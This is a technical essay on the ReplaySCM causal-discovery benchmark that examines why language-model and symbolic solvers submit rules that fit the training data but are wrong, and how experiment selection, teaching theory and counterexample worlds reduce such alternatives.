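Under the true rule, X2 copies X7 when X4 is 1 and X1 when X4 is 0. GPT-5.4 submitted X2 := X6 or X7. This rule failed in one held-out world, on a row where X1, X4 and X6 were 1 and X7 was 0. The true rule gives 0 there, but the submission gives 1.

The difference in length between the two rules depends partly on which operators the language has. ReplaySCM has no "if" operator. If it had one, the true rule could be written "if X4 then X7 else X1", which has size 4, and the wrong rule would still have size 3. A preference for short formulas therefore also favors rules that the chosen language can express briefly.

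Long models can fail as well. In another Ordered problem GPT-5.4 submitted a model of size 95 where the generating model had size 23. It fitted every training world but only three of the eight held-out worlds. The true rule for X1 was X2 xor X5, and GPT-5.4 wrote

X1 := ((not X2) and X5) or X6

The first part covers the case where X5 is 1 and X2 is 0. The rule relies on X6 for the opposite case. Since the model fitted every training row, in the training rows where X1 was free, X6 must have been 1 whenever X2 was 1 and X5 was 0, and 0 whenever X2 and X5 were equal. A held-out world that set X3 and X5 broke this pattern with a row in which X2 and X5 were 0 and X6 was 1.

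Grok 4's model of size 100, by contrast, passed every held-out world. One of its rules has size 22 where the original has size 7:

- original: X3 := (X5 and X7) xor (X4 or X6)
- Grok 4: X3 := (X7 and not ((X5 and X4) or (X5 and X6) or not (X5 or X4 or X6))) or ((not X7) and (X4 or X6))

The two formulas agree on all 16 combinations of their inputs. Grok 4 had found the right rule and written it out case by case. A fair measure of simplicity would have to use the shortest formula for each rule, not the one a solver submitted.

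There is still a good statistical reason to favor short rules. Few short formulas exist, so a wrong one is unlikely to fit a large and varied set of rows by chance. Long formulas are so numerous that many wrong ones will fit. Someone who knew how ReplaySCM generates its problems would also have reason to suspect a model with at most seven rules and a total size of 95. Its rules average at least 13.6 in size, while the longest generating rule in the whole benchmark has size 14. Researchers studying a cell can't make the same check, because nobody has published a size limit for its mechanisms.

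The symbolic search gives a rough test of the preference, since it tries formulas up to size 8 before longer ones. Of its models that fitted the training worlds in the full Ordered set, 61% also fitted every held-out world, and the rest failed on at least one new intervention. For GPT-5.4, 56% fitted every held-out world, but the comparison is imperfect because the symbolic search fitted the training worlds in many more problems.

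### Listing every model that fits

With a complete list of the models that fit, researchers would not have to infer from a failed search that no alternative exists. Guziolowski, Videla and colleagues (2013), in *Exhaustively characterizing feasible logic models of a signaling network*, set out to produce such lists for models of how signals travel through a cell. Researchers often fit these models by stochastic optimization, which improves a candidate through partly random changes. Guziolowski and colleagues point out that this method cannot guarantee that it has found the best model or report all the feasible ones. They instead use answer set programming, in which the researcher states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver works through all the possibilities. A later paper, *Designing Experiments to Discriminate Families of Logic Models*, uses the same software to choose experiments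 that distinguish between the models on the list.

The list is complete only for models built from the method's starting network, which contains interactions that biologists already consider possible. If the true model uses an interaction missing from that network, the list will not include it.

Language models do less well at making complete lists of alternatives. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a language model is given which variables respond when an experimenter disturbs another, and must propose causal graphs that explain the responses. Several graphs can fit because a disturbance reaches every variable downstream. For example, if A affects B and B affects C, adding a direct arrow from A to C doesn't change the data.

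In the largest version, 160 graphs fitted and each language model gave 160 answers. Every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 was valid, but many were repeats. GPT-5 found 71% of the graphs, Gemini 72% and Grok 58%. Drawing 160 times at random from the complete list, with repeats allowed, would find about 63% on average. In the hardest true-or-false problems, allowing three times as many answers did not reliably improve coverage, and Gemini's fell from about 47% to 37%.

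On the problem with 40 fitting formulas, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o found 9 and wrote that it had covered all the possibilities. Only eight different rules fit, and the nine formulas could have included all of them, so the example does not prove that GPT-4o missed a rule. Seven language models recovered none of the fitting formulas with four or five operators in the hardest problems, but this does not prove that they missed a rule either. With two inputs, every rule except xor and iff needs at most two operators from "not", "and" and "or", so most of the longer formulas are rewrites of shorter ones. The graph results do not count the same alternative twice, because each of the 160 graphs has a different set of arrows.

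They also did better on a small problem that used real data on six yeast genes. The data recorded whether yeast survived after researchers removed one gene or certain pairs of genes. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every hypothesis on the full list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86%. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 found none that fit the data. Newer language models may do better on all of these tasks.

Without a full list of possible hypotheses, a test can compare solvers but can't measure how many they missed. *GEAR* (2025) counts how many consistent and distinct hypotheses a language model produces, and stops after three bad ones because listing every possible hypothesis is infeasible. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets language models run experiments in a simulated laboratory, and checks both whether a model solves the task and whether it has the right hypothesis about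 the mechanism.

ReplaySCM's problems are small enough for a complete count if the class allows at most four parents per variable. The count uses truth tables, so it needs no limit on formula size. For an Ordered problem it works as follows:

1. Choose a non-root variable and take the training rows in which it is free.
2. Choose four earlier variables, or all three if there are only three, and group the rows by the values of those variables.
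3. If any group contains both a 0 and a 1 for the chosen variable, no rule on those inputs fits. Otherwise 2^u rules fit, where u is the number of combinations that never occur.
4. Repeat for every other set of earlier variables, and merge rules that appear under more than one set.

An ordinary computer could check all 253 sets in a ten-variable problem almost instantly. Because the order is known, any choice of fitting rules gives a model without loops, so the size of the version space is the product of the number of fitting rules for each variable. If every variable has exactly one fitting rule, the model is provably unique within the class.

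If the order is hidden, later variables can also be parents, and the number of possible parent sets rises to 882. Some combinations of rules now contain loops and must be discarded. But if only one rule fits each variable, the model is again unique and no further search is needed. Batzoglou reports time-limited searches over formulas rather than a count like this.

The work required rises quickly with the number of parents. In a system of 40 variables, each variable has 82,251 possible sets of four parents, which is still manageable. With eight parents, as some genes in higher animals may have, each variable has about 62 million possible sets, and each set has 256 combinations of parent values to fill in.

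## How a counterexample world is chosen and what it removes

If two models behave differently, some experiment can tell them apart. Researchers can therefore rule out alternatives by adding training worlds on which the models that still fit give different results. A counterexample world for an alternative is an added training world on which that alternative and the generating model give different results, so the alternative no longer fits.

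### The elimination loop

The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a model that fits all the worlds so far.
2. Look for a rival that also fits them, and for an intervention under which the two models predict different results.
3. Obtain the true result of that intervention.
4. Add the result to the training worlds and discard every candidate that does not match it.
5. Repeat until step 2 turns up no rival.

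Each round discards at least one of the two models, because they made different predictions about the same result. It can discard both, along with any other models that make the same wrong prediction, including ones nobody has written down. If the class is finite, the loop must therefore end, but the last model may not be the only one that fits unless the search in step 2 covered the whole class.

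Once both models are written down, finding an intervention that separates them is usually easy. In a problem with ten variables, there are 1,161 ways to hold up to three variables at fixed values, counting no intervention as one of them. With 8 settings of the roots, a program has to run each model at most 9,288 times to compare them on all of these. (It may have to set more variables if the models differ only in rarer conditions.)

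Language models can do this step too. Batzoglou found that, across the two versions of ReplaySCM's Alternative-SCM task, GPT-5.4 produced 180 second models that fitted the training worlds, and the experiments it proposed worked for all 180. The proposed experiments worked for 187 of 189 such models from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42 of 51 from Kimi K2 Thinking, a weaker model from Moonshot AI.

### Choosing with and without the answer

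Many experiments may separate a pair of models, but some remove far more of the other candidates. Which one is best depends on whether the person choosing already knows the true model.

A benchmark builder does. The builder can simulate any world with the generating model and count the alternatives that would fail on it. Write S for the set of candidates that still fit, M(w) for the results that model M predicts in world w, and M* for the generating model. The builder picks the world w with the largest value of

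removed(w) = number of models M in S with M(w) ≠ M*(w)

A scientist has to run the experiment to learn its result, so the choice should be a good one whatever the result turns out to be. The candidates in S fall into groups that predict the same result, and only one group will survive. A cautious scientist picks the world w with the smallest value of

worst(w) = size of the largest group of models in S that predict the same result for w

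Suppose that exactly one of eight switches controls a lamp and nobody has tested any of them, so there are eight candidates. A builder who knows that the third switch is the right one can turn it on alone. The lamp lights, and this single result refutes the other seven candidates. A scientist who doesn't know which switch is right can also turn on one alone, but the lamp will probably stay dark, leaving seven candidates. Turning on any four switches together leaves four candidates whether or not the lamp lights.

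| Test | Left if the lamp lights | Left if it stays dark | Average left | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one switch on | 1 | 7 | 6.25 | 0.54 bits |
| four switches on | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 bit |

The last two columns treat the eight candidates as equally likely. The average is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of candidates. Information here is the entropy of the result,

−Σ (n/N) · log2(n/N)

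where N is the number of candidates and the sum runs over the groups, each of size n. A scientist who cares about typical progress more than the worst case can pick the experiment with the highest entropy. Candidates need not be equally likely for this, since probabilities can replace the shares n/N.

### The least number of worlds

If each world has at most m distinguishable results, then k worlds have at most m^k sequences of results. A scientist who wants to be sure of identifying the true model among N candidates needs a different sequence for each of them, so

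k ≥ log N / log m

For eight switches and a lamp that is either on or off, N is 8 and m is 2, so at least three tests are needed. Three are enough if each test halves the remaining candidates. Choosing later tests based on earlier results does not lower the bound.

The bound applies to the scientist, who must be able to arrive at any of the eight candidates. It does not apply to the builder, who only has to refute the rivals of one candidate and needed only one test to do so.

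A world in ReplaySCM has many more than two possible results. With 12 rows and six variables left free, there are 72 values to predict, and so in principle 2^72 results. This makes the bound too low to be of much use for estimating how many worlds are necessary. A stricter limit applies because each row shows only one combination of inputs for each rule. For the last variable of a ten-variable Ordered problem, at least 380 of the 512 input combinations were missing. If every true-or-false rule is a candidate, showing all the missing combinations takes at least 32 more worlds of 12 rows. Knowing the answer would not let the builder use fewer worlds, because for each missing combination there is a legal rule that is wrong only there.

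### Removing the eight rules for X5

GPT-5.4's wrong rule for X5 had the right four parents but differed from the true rule at the inputs 0000, 1100 and 1101, written in the order X3, X4, X6, X7. If these three are the only combinations missing from the training rows in which X5 is free, and the solver knows the four parents, then exactly eight rules fit those rows.

The table shows what happens if a builder tests 0000 first, then 1100, then 1101. The true outputs are 1, 0 and 0.

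| Output at 0000 | Output at 1100 | Output at 1101 | Rule | Test that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | true rule | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | | 1101 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | | 1100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | submission, corrected at 0000 | 1100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | | 0000 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | | 0000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | GPT-5.4's submission | 0000 |

The row with 0000 refutes the submission and three other rules, but four rules still fit. The row with 1100 leaves two rules, and the row with 1101 leaves only the true one.

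GPT-5.4's submission is the easiest of the seven wrong rules to rule out, because it is wrong at all three inputs and any one of the three rows would refute it. But if only the first row were added, a solver could change the submission's output at 0000 from 0 to 1, fit all the training data again, and still be wrong at 1100 and 1101. Ruling out all seven rules takes all three rows, because three of the rules are wrong at only one input each, and each of those needs a different row to refute it.

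One world has more than enough rows to cover all three inputs if X3, X4, X6 and X7 are set separately in each row. If each intervened variable has to keep one value throughout the world, an experimenter could use do(X3=1, X4=1, X6=0). If X7 takes both values in that world, its rows include 1100 and 1101, and only two rules would still fit. A world that reaches only 0000 would leave four. Both worlds refute the submission, so a builder who checked only for that would have no reason to prefer the first.

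A row can also test several rules at once. If another variable has two missing combinations, 32 models fit in all. Three well-chosen rows could remove 31 of them if two of those rows also supply the other variable's missing inputs and leave that variable free.

### The fewest examples a teacher needs

The builder is like a teacher who knows the answer and picks examples for a student. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how hard this is by the teaching dimension of a class of rules. For each rule, they count the fewest labeled examples needed to rule out every other rule in the class. The teaching dimension is the largest of these counts. They require the examples to work for any student whose answer fits them, which stops the teacher and student from agreeing on a secret code.

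The eight-switch class has teaching dimension 1, and the class of eight rules for X5 has teaching dimension 3. Some classes need many more examples. For instance, a lock with three on-off switches may open at exactly one of their eight settings or never open, which makes nine candidates. If the lock opens, the teacher only has to show the setting that opens it. If it never opens, the teacher has to show all eight settings, because leaving one out would leave a rival that opens there. Goldman and Kearns prove that no class can need more than one example for each rival, which is the number needed for the lock that never opens.

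They also prove that whenever a class is this hard to teach, removing a single rule reduces its teaching dimension to 1. For the lock, this is the rule that no setting opens it, and someone who knows in advance that some setting does has already removed that rule.

In the worst case, a scientist choosing single tests can't do better than the teacher. The tests that identify the true rule would also serve as a set of teaching examples, so their number is at least the teaching dimension. The scientist can need more tests than that. With the lock that is known to open, a teacher needs one example, but a scientist may have to try seven settings before knowing which one works.

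A theorem in the same paper explains why each test in the X5 example removed exactly half of the remaining rules. It applies to classes closed under xor, meaning that combining any two rules in the class with xor gives another rule in the class. The class of all true-or-false rules on four inputs has this property.

The proof pairs wrong rules that fit a new row with wrong rules that don't. Let f be the true rule, g a wrong rule that the new row refutes, and h a wrong rule that it does not refute. The combined rule f xor g xor h fits the old rows, because f and g agree there and the output is the same as h's. It fails on the new row, because f and g differ there and the output is the reverse of h's correct one. Each wrong rule that fits the new row therefore has its own partner that doesn't, so any row that refutes at least one wrong rule removes at least half of those remaining. For X5,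 the number of wrong rules falls from 7 to 3, then to 1, then to 0.

The guarantee fails for a class limited to short formulas, because the xor of two short formulas may have no short equivalent. In such a class, one row might remove nearly all the rivals or only one. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proves that even a teacher who knows the answer can need exponentially many examples when the rule is a fairly short formula (polynomial in size) that uses only "and" and "or".

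No known method quickly finds the smallest set of examples in every case. Goldman and Kearns show that the problem is equivalent to minimum set cover, which means covering a list of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the objects are the rivals, and each possible example corresponds to the set of rivals it refutes. A greedy method that always picks the example refuting the most remaining rivals comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

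The greedy method can pick more worlds than necessary, even with only six rivals. Suppose world P refutes rivals 1, 2 and 3, world Q refutes 4, 5 and 6, and world R refutes 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method picks R first because it refutes the most rivals, and then needs P to refute 3 and Q to refute 6. P and Q alone would have refuted all six.

### How ReplaySCM's generator picks its worlds

Batzoglou's generator applies the greedy method to a limited list of shortcuts, which are rival formulas of size at most 5 that match the training rows for a variable but differ from its true rule. It proposes 170 to 340 candidate worlds, simulates them with the generating model, and adds the one that rules out the most remaining shortcuts. The search runs for 8 to 17 rounds or restarts. The generator accepts a problem only if the worlds rule out a required share of the shortcuts, between 75% and 95%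 depending on the group of problems.

In a second stage, the generator searches for longer rivals, up to size 8. When a small world separates many of them from the true rule, the generator adds it to the training worlds. Accepted problems have up to three such additions, so most of the benchmark's training sets contain between 8 and 11 worlds rather than the initial target of 8. Batzoglou reports that stronger filtering of this kind improved results on the held-out worlds in Ordered problems and narrowed the gap between training and held-out results in Hidden-order problems.

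The required cut is a share of the shortcuts, so it does not limit how many remain. If 400 shortcuts fitted at the start, a problem could pass with 100 left under the loosest threshold and 20 under the strictest. One of GPT-5.4's wrong rules, X2 := X6 or X7, fitted every training world of its problem and, at size 3, was short enough to be on the list. The generator may not have considered X6 as a parent of X2, or the rule may have been among the shortcuts that the threshold allowed to remain.

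GPT-5.4's rule for X5 was too long to be a target for a counterexample world, even in its shorter equivalent form. A world chosen to remove a different rule could still have removed it, because every model has to fit every world in the training data, however long its formulas are.

The generator could not have added the held-out world that exposed the error at 0000, even if that world had ranked first, because training worlds may not use the held-out interventions. The generator would have needed another way to reach 0000.

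### Counterexamples in query learning and program synthesis

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) analyzed this loop long before anyone used it to test language models. In the paper, a learner can propose a complete hypothesis and ask whether it is right. The answer to this equivalence query is either yes or a counterexample, an input on which the hypothesis and the truth disagree. The learner cannot choose the counterexample and has to succeed even when it is unhelpful.

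With eight switches, a learner might first propose that the first switch controls the lamp. An unhelpful counterexample would show only the first switch on and the lamp off, which rules out only that proposal. If every counterexample is like this, the learner can need seven proposals to rule out all but one candidate.

Angluin describes a faster strategy that works if the learner may propose rules outside the class. The learner proposes the rule that matches, on each input, the majority of the remaining candidates. In the example, the first proposal is that the lamp is on whenever more than four of the eight switches are on. This is certainly wrong, but any counterexample to it also refutes at least half of the candidates. The learner therefore needs at most log2 N proposals, or three for eight switches.

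The strategy needs only one counterexample for X5. The eight rules split evenly at each missing input, and Angluin's version predicts 0 in a tie, so the first proposal gives 0 at all three inputs. The true rule gives 1, 0 and 0, so the only possible counterexample is 0000. The four remaining rules all give 1 at 0000 and split evenly at the other two inputs. The next proposal therefore gives 1, 0 and 0, which matches the true rule, so the answer is yes.

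The yes does the work of the two missing rows. It confirms the outputs at 1100 and 1101 without anyone showing them. A benchmark builder can give such an answer by comparing truth tables, but no single laboratory experiment can. Angluin notes that even a human expert may be unable to answer equivalence queries correctly, and proposes replacing them with random tests. Before accepting its i-th hypothesis, the learner checks it on

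(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

random examples, rounded up. If the hypothesis matches them all, the learner stops. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accepted hypothesis is then wrong on less than a share ε of new examples. For an error below 1% with 95% confidence, the first hypothesis has to pass 369 tests.

This guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the tests. If the source never produces 0000, a rule that is wrong for that input can pass any number of tests drawn from it. Deliberately setting the four parents to 0 would reveal the error in one test.

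Programmers use a similar loop to write software. In sketching, a programmer writes most of a program but leaves holes, and a synthesizer fills them in so that the result matches a specification. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), express the problem as

there is a c such that, for every input x, P(x) = S(x, c)

where P is the specification, S is the sketch and c is the content of the holes. Checking every input for every possible c would take far too long, so the synthesizer alternates between two simpler tasks. Solar-Lezama, in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis* (2009), describes how it starts with one random input and finds a c that works for that input. A validator then checks the completed program on all allowed inputs. If it finds one that fails, the synthesizer adds that input to its list and finds a new c that works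 for the whole list.

One of Solar-Lezama's examples is a program that must double a number x by multiplying it by an unknown constant. If the first input is 0, every constant works, and the synthesizer might choose 5. The validator could then return x = 3, for which the program gives 15 instead of 6. Only 2 works for both inputs, and the validator accepts it.

A few inputs are often enough even for complicated programs. With this method, Solar-Lezama and colleagues synthesized the most complex part of an implementation of AES, a standard cipher, in about an hour. One reason, according to the University of Washington's project page *Program Synthesis*, is that a single input typically rules out about 90% of the incorrect candidates. If each new input ruled out 90% of those remaining, nine inputs would reduce a billion candidates to about one. A row that tests only the rule for X5 is much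 less powerful, because its result is a single 0 or 1.

According to the same page, counterexamples are weaker for programs with several parts running at once, because each counterexample is a particular ordering of steps and some candidates do not contain all of those steps. Causal models in ReplaySCM do not have this problem because they all share the same variables, so any intervention tests every candidate.

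Solar-Lezama's validator needs a full specification, which a benchmark builder has but a scientist does not. The synthesizer in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) works without one. It builds loop-free programs from a library of components and can query an oracle for the correct output on any input it chooses. It first finds a program that matches the examples so far. It then looks for a second program that also matches them, together with a distinguishing input, on which the two programs give different outputs. The oracle's answer refutes at least one of the programs, and the process repeats until no such second program exists.

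Jha and colleagues use the method to work out what deliberately obscured malware does. An analyst can run such a program and record its output, even if its code is nearly unreadable. If the library of components lacks one that the true program needs, the loop can end with a single program that matches every example and is still wrong.

### Choosing experiments in the laboratory

In 2000 Trey Ideker, Vesteinn Thorsson and Richard Karp proposed a loop of this kind for gene networks. One program, the predictor, finds Boolean networks that match the measured gene activity. A second, the chooser, uses entropy to pick the next perturbation, such as switching off a gene. A biologist then runs the experiment and returns the result to the predictor. The three researchers tested the method on simulated networks, where the true wiring is known.

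A later study of yeast, *Validation and refinement of gene-regulatory pathways on a network of physical interactions*, applied the approach in the laboratory. Its starting models did not specify whether some interactions activate or repress a gene. Each uncertain interaction can double the number of models, so ten could give 1,024. The researchers treated the alternatives as equally likely and ranked possible perturbations by how much information they expected each to provide. They carried out four of the highest-ranking perturbations and used the measurements to refine the model.

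Laboratory measurements are noisy, so a result that disagrees with a model makes that model less probable without eliminating it. Ranking perturbations by expected information still works, because it measures how much each result is likely to change the probabilities of the candidate models. But the ranking only takes account of the candidates on the list, so a perturbation that would expose an interaction missing from all of them may rank last.

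Language models have more trouble running a series of experiments than telling apart two causal models they can already see. *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026) tests language-model agents on tasks in which they choose experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. The harder tasks add a penalty for each experiment or conflicting evidence. Of the errors with an identified cause, 94.4% came from how the agents designed their experiments in the linear setting, where effects are proportional to their causes, and 84.5% in the nonlinear setting. The rest came from drawing the wrong conclusion from the data.

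In the linear setting, agents with larger experiment budgets covered more of the possible conditions but did not reliably run controlled experiments, which isolate the effect of one variable. In the nonlinear setting, larger budgets led to more controlled experiments and more accurate estimates of how the size of a cause affects its result.

The agents also failed to use data they already had. Among the runs with stored observational data, the agents had enough to identify the causal parents but failed to build an estimator from it in 80% of linear cases and 68% of nonlinear ones. These percentages do not contradict the error figures, which describe a different set of cases, but they do suggest that a better rule for choosing experiments would fix only part of the problem.

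## What happened when ReplaySCM added worlds

Batzoglou used the 100 generating models that appear in every disclosure setting to measure the effect of extra evidence. Each model has an Ordered and a Hidden-order version, and each version has three sets of training worlds, each providing more evidence than the last. The eight held-out worlds stay the same throughout, so the difficulty of the final test doesn't change.

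### Three sets of training worlds

The first set contains the 8 to 11 training worlds that the generator originally produced.

The second, Extra Worlds, adds three or four worlds to each problem (3.09 on average). A program simulates candidate worlds that have no intervention or set a single variable, leaving out any intervention used in the held-out worlds. It picks the candidates that most improve coverage, which Batzoglou again measures mostly on sets of three earlier variables. The program does not use solvers' answers to choose worlds.

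The third set, Counterexample Audit, starts from Extra Worlds and adds more in three steps:

1. Add simulated worlds until coverage is complete for every non-root variable.
2. Take every alternative that a language model or the symbolic search submitted for the Extra Worlds problems. If one still fits, add a world that refutes it.
3. Run bnlearn with exact rule fitting from 50 random seeds on each problem, and add worlds against any alternatives it finds.

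The finished problems have 11 to 23 training worlds, with an average of 14.27. They already had 11 to 14 with Extra Worlds, so at least one problem needed no more worlds and at least one received at least nine more. The two versions of a problem can end up with different worlds because solvers may have found different alternatives for each.

### How many problems still had alternatives

| Out of 100 problems | Original | Extra Worlds | Counterexample Audit |
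|---|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 0.8949 | 0.9815 | 1.0 |
| Problems with full coverage | 2 | 42 | 100 |
| Problems with a discovered alternative, order given | 76 | 34 | 0 |
| Problems with a discovered alternative, order hidden | 72 | 34 | 0 |

Extra Worlds more than halved the number of problems with a discovered alternative, even though its worlds weren't chosen to refute particular answers. The zeros in the last column are partly a result of the method, because Batzoglou kept adding worlds until every known alternative failed.

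The coverage figures also give a minimum for how many problems really have an alternative, found or not. Suppose that A=1, B=1, C=0 never occurs in the training rows where a later variable V is free. Then the rule

V := (true rule) xor (A and B and not C)

fits every training row, because the part in the second bracket is always 0 there. It is a legal answer, and it differs from the true rule whenever the missing combination does occur. Every problem without full coverage therefore has at least one surviving alternative. That makes at least 98 of the original problems and at least 58 of those with Extra Worlds. Since solvers found alternatives in only 34 of the Extra Worlds problems in each setting, they missed at least 24 of the 58.

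Complete coverage removes this guarantee, but larger combinations can still be missing. In ten-variable problems, some must be missing, because the last variable has 512 input combinations and even 23 worlds of 12 rows contain only 276 rows. Many legal rules for that variable therefore still fit after the Counterexample Audit, although they may all be complicated rules that solvers are unlikely to submit.

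### Problems that a solver fitted both times

The number of discovered alternatives could have fallen simply because fewer answers fit the training worlds. A solver reveals an alternative only when its answer fits those worlds, and the nine language models produced 415 fitting answers with the original worlds but only 318 with Extra Worlds.

Batzoglou therefore also compares only the problems that the same solver fitted both times. In the table, "18 → 7" means that the solver gave 18 alternatives with the original worlds and 7 with Extra Worlds.

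| Solver | Order given: fitted both times | Order given: alternatives | Order hidden: fitted both times | Order hidden: alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44 | 18 → 7 | 33 | 14 → 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 12 → 6 | 15 | 5 → 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 3 → 1 | 9 | 0 → 0 |
| all nine language models | 131 | 44 → 15 | 84 | 32 → 17 |
| bnlearn with rule fitting | 100 | 38 → 18 | 99 | 44 → 24 |
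| symbolic exact search | 94 | 30 → 14 | 62 | 25 → 14 |

The drop remains under the restriction. The best evidence comes from bnlearn with rule fitting. It fitted all 100 Ordered problems both times, so the comparison excluded none of them, and its alternatives still fell from 38 to 18.

With the order hidden, the share of GPT-5.4's fitting answers that were alternatives fell from 58% to 40%. Restricting the comparison to the 33 problems it fitted both times removes about half of this apparent improvement. The share then falls from 42% to 33%, a difference of three problems, which would be weak evidence on its own.

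### Fewer fitting answers, more correct ones

With more training worlds, a fitting answer became a much better sign of success on the held-out worlds. This is the share of GPT-5.4's fitting answers that also fitted all eight held-out worlds:

| | Original | Extra Worlds | Counterexample Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order given | 69% (40 of 58) | 84% (53 of 63) | 100% (53 of 53) |
| Order hidden | 50% (31 of 62) | 77% (33 of 43) | 100% (43 of 43) |

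Claude Opus 4.6 improved in the same way, from 62% to 89% and then to 100% with the order given, and from 54% to 85% and then to 100% with it hidden. Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception when the order was hidden. All 11 of its fitting answers passed with the original worlds, but only 16 of 18 passed with Extra Worlds.

The 100% in the last column follows from the fact that none of these answers was an alternative. They all matched the generating model in every mechanism, so they had to be right under every intervention.

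Adding worlds often made the training worlds harder to fit. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 fitted 62% of the original problems but only 43% with Extra Worlds, and again 43% after the Counterexample Audit (43 of 99, because one answer is missing). Nine language models each worked in two settings, giving 18 comparisons between the original worlds and Extra Worlds. The number of fitted problems fell in 12 comparisons, rose in 4 and stayed at zero in 2. One of the rises was for GPT-5.4 with the order given, which fitted 58 problems with the original worlds, 63 with Extra Worlds and 53 after the Counterexample Audit.

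Stricter evidence explains both changes, because an added world can rule out a wrong model that used to fit but never the correct one. If a solver kept proposing the same models, fewer would fit, and a larger share of those that fit would be correct.

Subtracting the alternatives from GPT-5.4's fitting answers shows how many of its models were correct:

| GPT-5.4's fitting answers | Original | Extra Worlds | Counterexample Audit |
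|---|---|---|---|
| Order given: correct in every mechanism | 31 | 50 | 53 |
| Order given: alternatives | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Order hidden: correct in every mechanism | 26 | 26 | 43 |
| Order hidden: alternatives | 36 | 17 | 0 |

With the order hidden, Extra Worlds reduced both GPT-5.4's fitting answers and its alternatives by 19, while the number of correct models stayed at 26. After the Counterexample Audit, the number of correct models rose to 43, but the number of fitting answers did not change.

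The same trend appears in the totals for all nine language models across both settings. The number of fitting answers went from 415 to 318 to 328, while the number of correct causal models rose from 213 to 251 to 328. The solvers ended up finding the true model about 50% more often, although they would appear to have got worse if scored only on fit to the training worlds.

Some incorrect models pass every held-out world. With Extra Worlds and the order hidden, 33 of GPT-5.4's models passed them all, but only 26 were correct.

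Even answers that did not fit all the training worlds seem to have improved. Across all its answers, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 49% of the held-out worlds in the original Hidden-order problems and 67% with Extra Worlds. Batzoglou's 95% interval for the gain is 9 to 24 points. GPT-5.4 went from 75% to 88% when the order was given. The weakest models' scores changed only slightly, some up and some down.

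### Did longer prompts do some of the damage?

More worlds also mean a longer prompt. A language model without tools has to check each candidate rule against every row by reasoning, and a problem with 23 worlds has at least twice as many rows as any original problem. Some of the lost fits could be due to the longer prompt rather than the extra evidence. Batzoglou acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the two effects.

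The published counts allow a partial check. If a solver fails on a problem it previously solved correctly, stricter evidence cannot explain the failure, because the correct model still fits.

With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 had submitted 26 correct models and 36 alternatives for the original problems. With Extra Worlds, it failed to fit 22 of the 36 problems where it had submitted an alternative, as we would expect from stricter evidence. But it also failed to fit 7 of the 26 problems it had previously got right. Those seven failures must have another cause, possibly the longer prompt or chance, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently when run again.

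Across all nine language models and both settings, the corresponding losses are 126 of 202 alternatives (62%) and 74 of 213 correct causal models (35%). The comparison is rough because the problems that a language model had solved correctly were probably easier. Still, losing about a third of the correct causal models is too much to ignore, and with one stored answer per language model and problem, we can't tell how much of that loss is due to chance.

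A better test would add copies of worlds that the original problems already contain. The copies would lengthen the prompts without ruling out any more causal models, so stricter evidence could not explain a fall in the number of fits. Running the original prompts again would show how much the answers vary by chance.

The symbolic search does not read a prompt, but with the order hidden, it fitted 77 of the original problems and only 63 with Extra Worlds. Added worlds can therefore make fitting harder for reasons unrelated to reading. After the Counterexample Audit, however, the search fitted 95. More evidence leaves fewer candidate rules for each variable, which may have let the program find a complete model before it reached its search limits, but Batzoglou does not explain the increase.

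### What 328 correct answers can bound

After the Counterexample Audit, the language models produced 328 answers that fitted all the training worlds (191 with the order given and 137 with it hidden), and none of them was an alternative. With Extra Worlds, 67 of the 318 fitting answers (21%) had been alternatives. At that rate, about 69 of the 328 would have been alternatives.

How much this result matters depends on whether the 328 answers were new. If they had been used to choose the added worlds, finding no alternatives among them would have been guaranteed.

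Suppose 1,000 wrong models fit a problem and solvers have produced ten of them. A builder can add worlds that refute those ten, but in the worst case the other 990 still fit. Checking the same ten again would suggest that no wrong models remain. Only a new sample of the models that still fit could reveal the others.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a version of this point. They start with a random sample of the models that fit and discard those that later experiments refute. The remainder is still a fair sample of all the surviving models if the experiments were fixed in advance, but generally not if someone chose them by looking at the sample. They therefore use one sample to help choose experiments and draw a fresh one to estimate the remaining risk.

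Their procedure also differs from Batzoglou's Counterexample Audit in when it stops. The audit stops when a list of known alternatives is empty. Their procedure checks the whole set of models that still fit, and stops only when no permitted experiment up to a set cost would separate any two of them.

Batzoglou says the language-model answers used to choose worlds were for the Extra Worlds problems. The 328 answers are for the finished Counterexample Audit problems, so they appear to be new. But Batzoglou never explicitly says that no alternative found at this stage led to another added world and a rerun.

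The dates in the log support the view that at least some of the answers were new. According to the log, Claude Opus 4.6 gave all its answers on 13 April 2026, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave all its answers on 24 April. If the log is complete, the worlds were final by 13 April, so V4 Pro's 33 fitting answers cannot have influenced them.

With rule fitting, bnlearn fitted all 200 Counterexample Audit problems without producing an alternative. This result is weaker evidence because Batzoglou had used repeated runs of the same program to choose the worlds.

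Assume that all 328 answers were new. If n independent answers include no alternatives, then with 95% confidence the rate at which such answers are alternatives is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. For 328 answers, the limit would be 0.9%.

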